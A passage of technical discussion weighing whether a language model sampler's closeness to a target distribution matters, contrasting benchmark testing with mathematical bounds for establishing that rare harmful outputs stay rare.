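The argument that sampling accuracy matters is strongest for safety claims about rare events. To show with 95% confidence that a harmful output has a probability below one in a million, a developer would need about three million samples with no harmful outputs. A mathematical guarantee could avoid the need for this sampling by transferring what is known about π* to the sampler. A benchmark score gives no such assurance, because a sampler can answer every test question correctly and still produce a disastrous response one time in 10,000. Accuracy also matters when the goal is to produce the distribution itself.

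Sampling can be better than search even for a developer who only wants a high reward. Rohatgi and colleagues cite evidence that sampling is more robust to errors in value estimates, and they give their own example in which search fails even when the estimates are perfect.

The opposing argument is that users receive responses, not distributions, and π* is only a means of improving those responses. In the mathematics experiments of Golowich and colleagues, larger errors in the value function often went with higher accuracy. The trivia experiment shows that closeness to π* can be harmful when the reward is wrong. A developer can also test the deployed sampler without knowing its distance from π*, and can check each response before a user sees it.

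For outcomes common enough to count, the second argument is more convincing, since direct tests measure what users will get, including the effects of both kinds of error. For rare harms, direct tests are too small, and the usual theorems are mostly too weak because they bound total variation distance, and a bound of 0.01 allows a harm rate of 1%. A safety claim about rare events needs a bound on how much the sampler can amplify them and evidence that they are rare under the reference distribution. Best-of-n has such a bound relative to the base model, and it holds even if the reward model is wrong.
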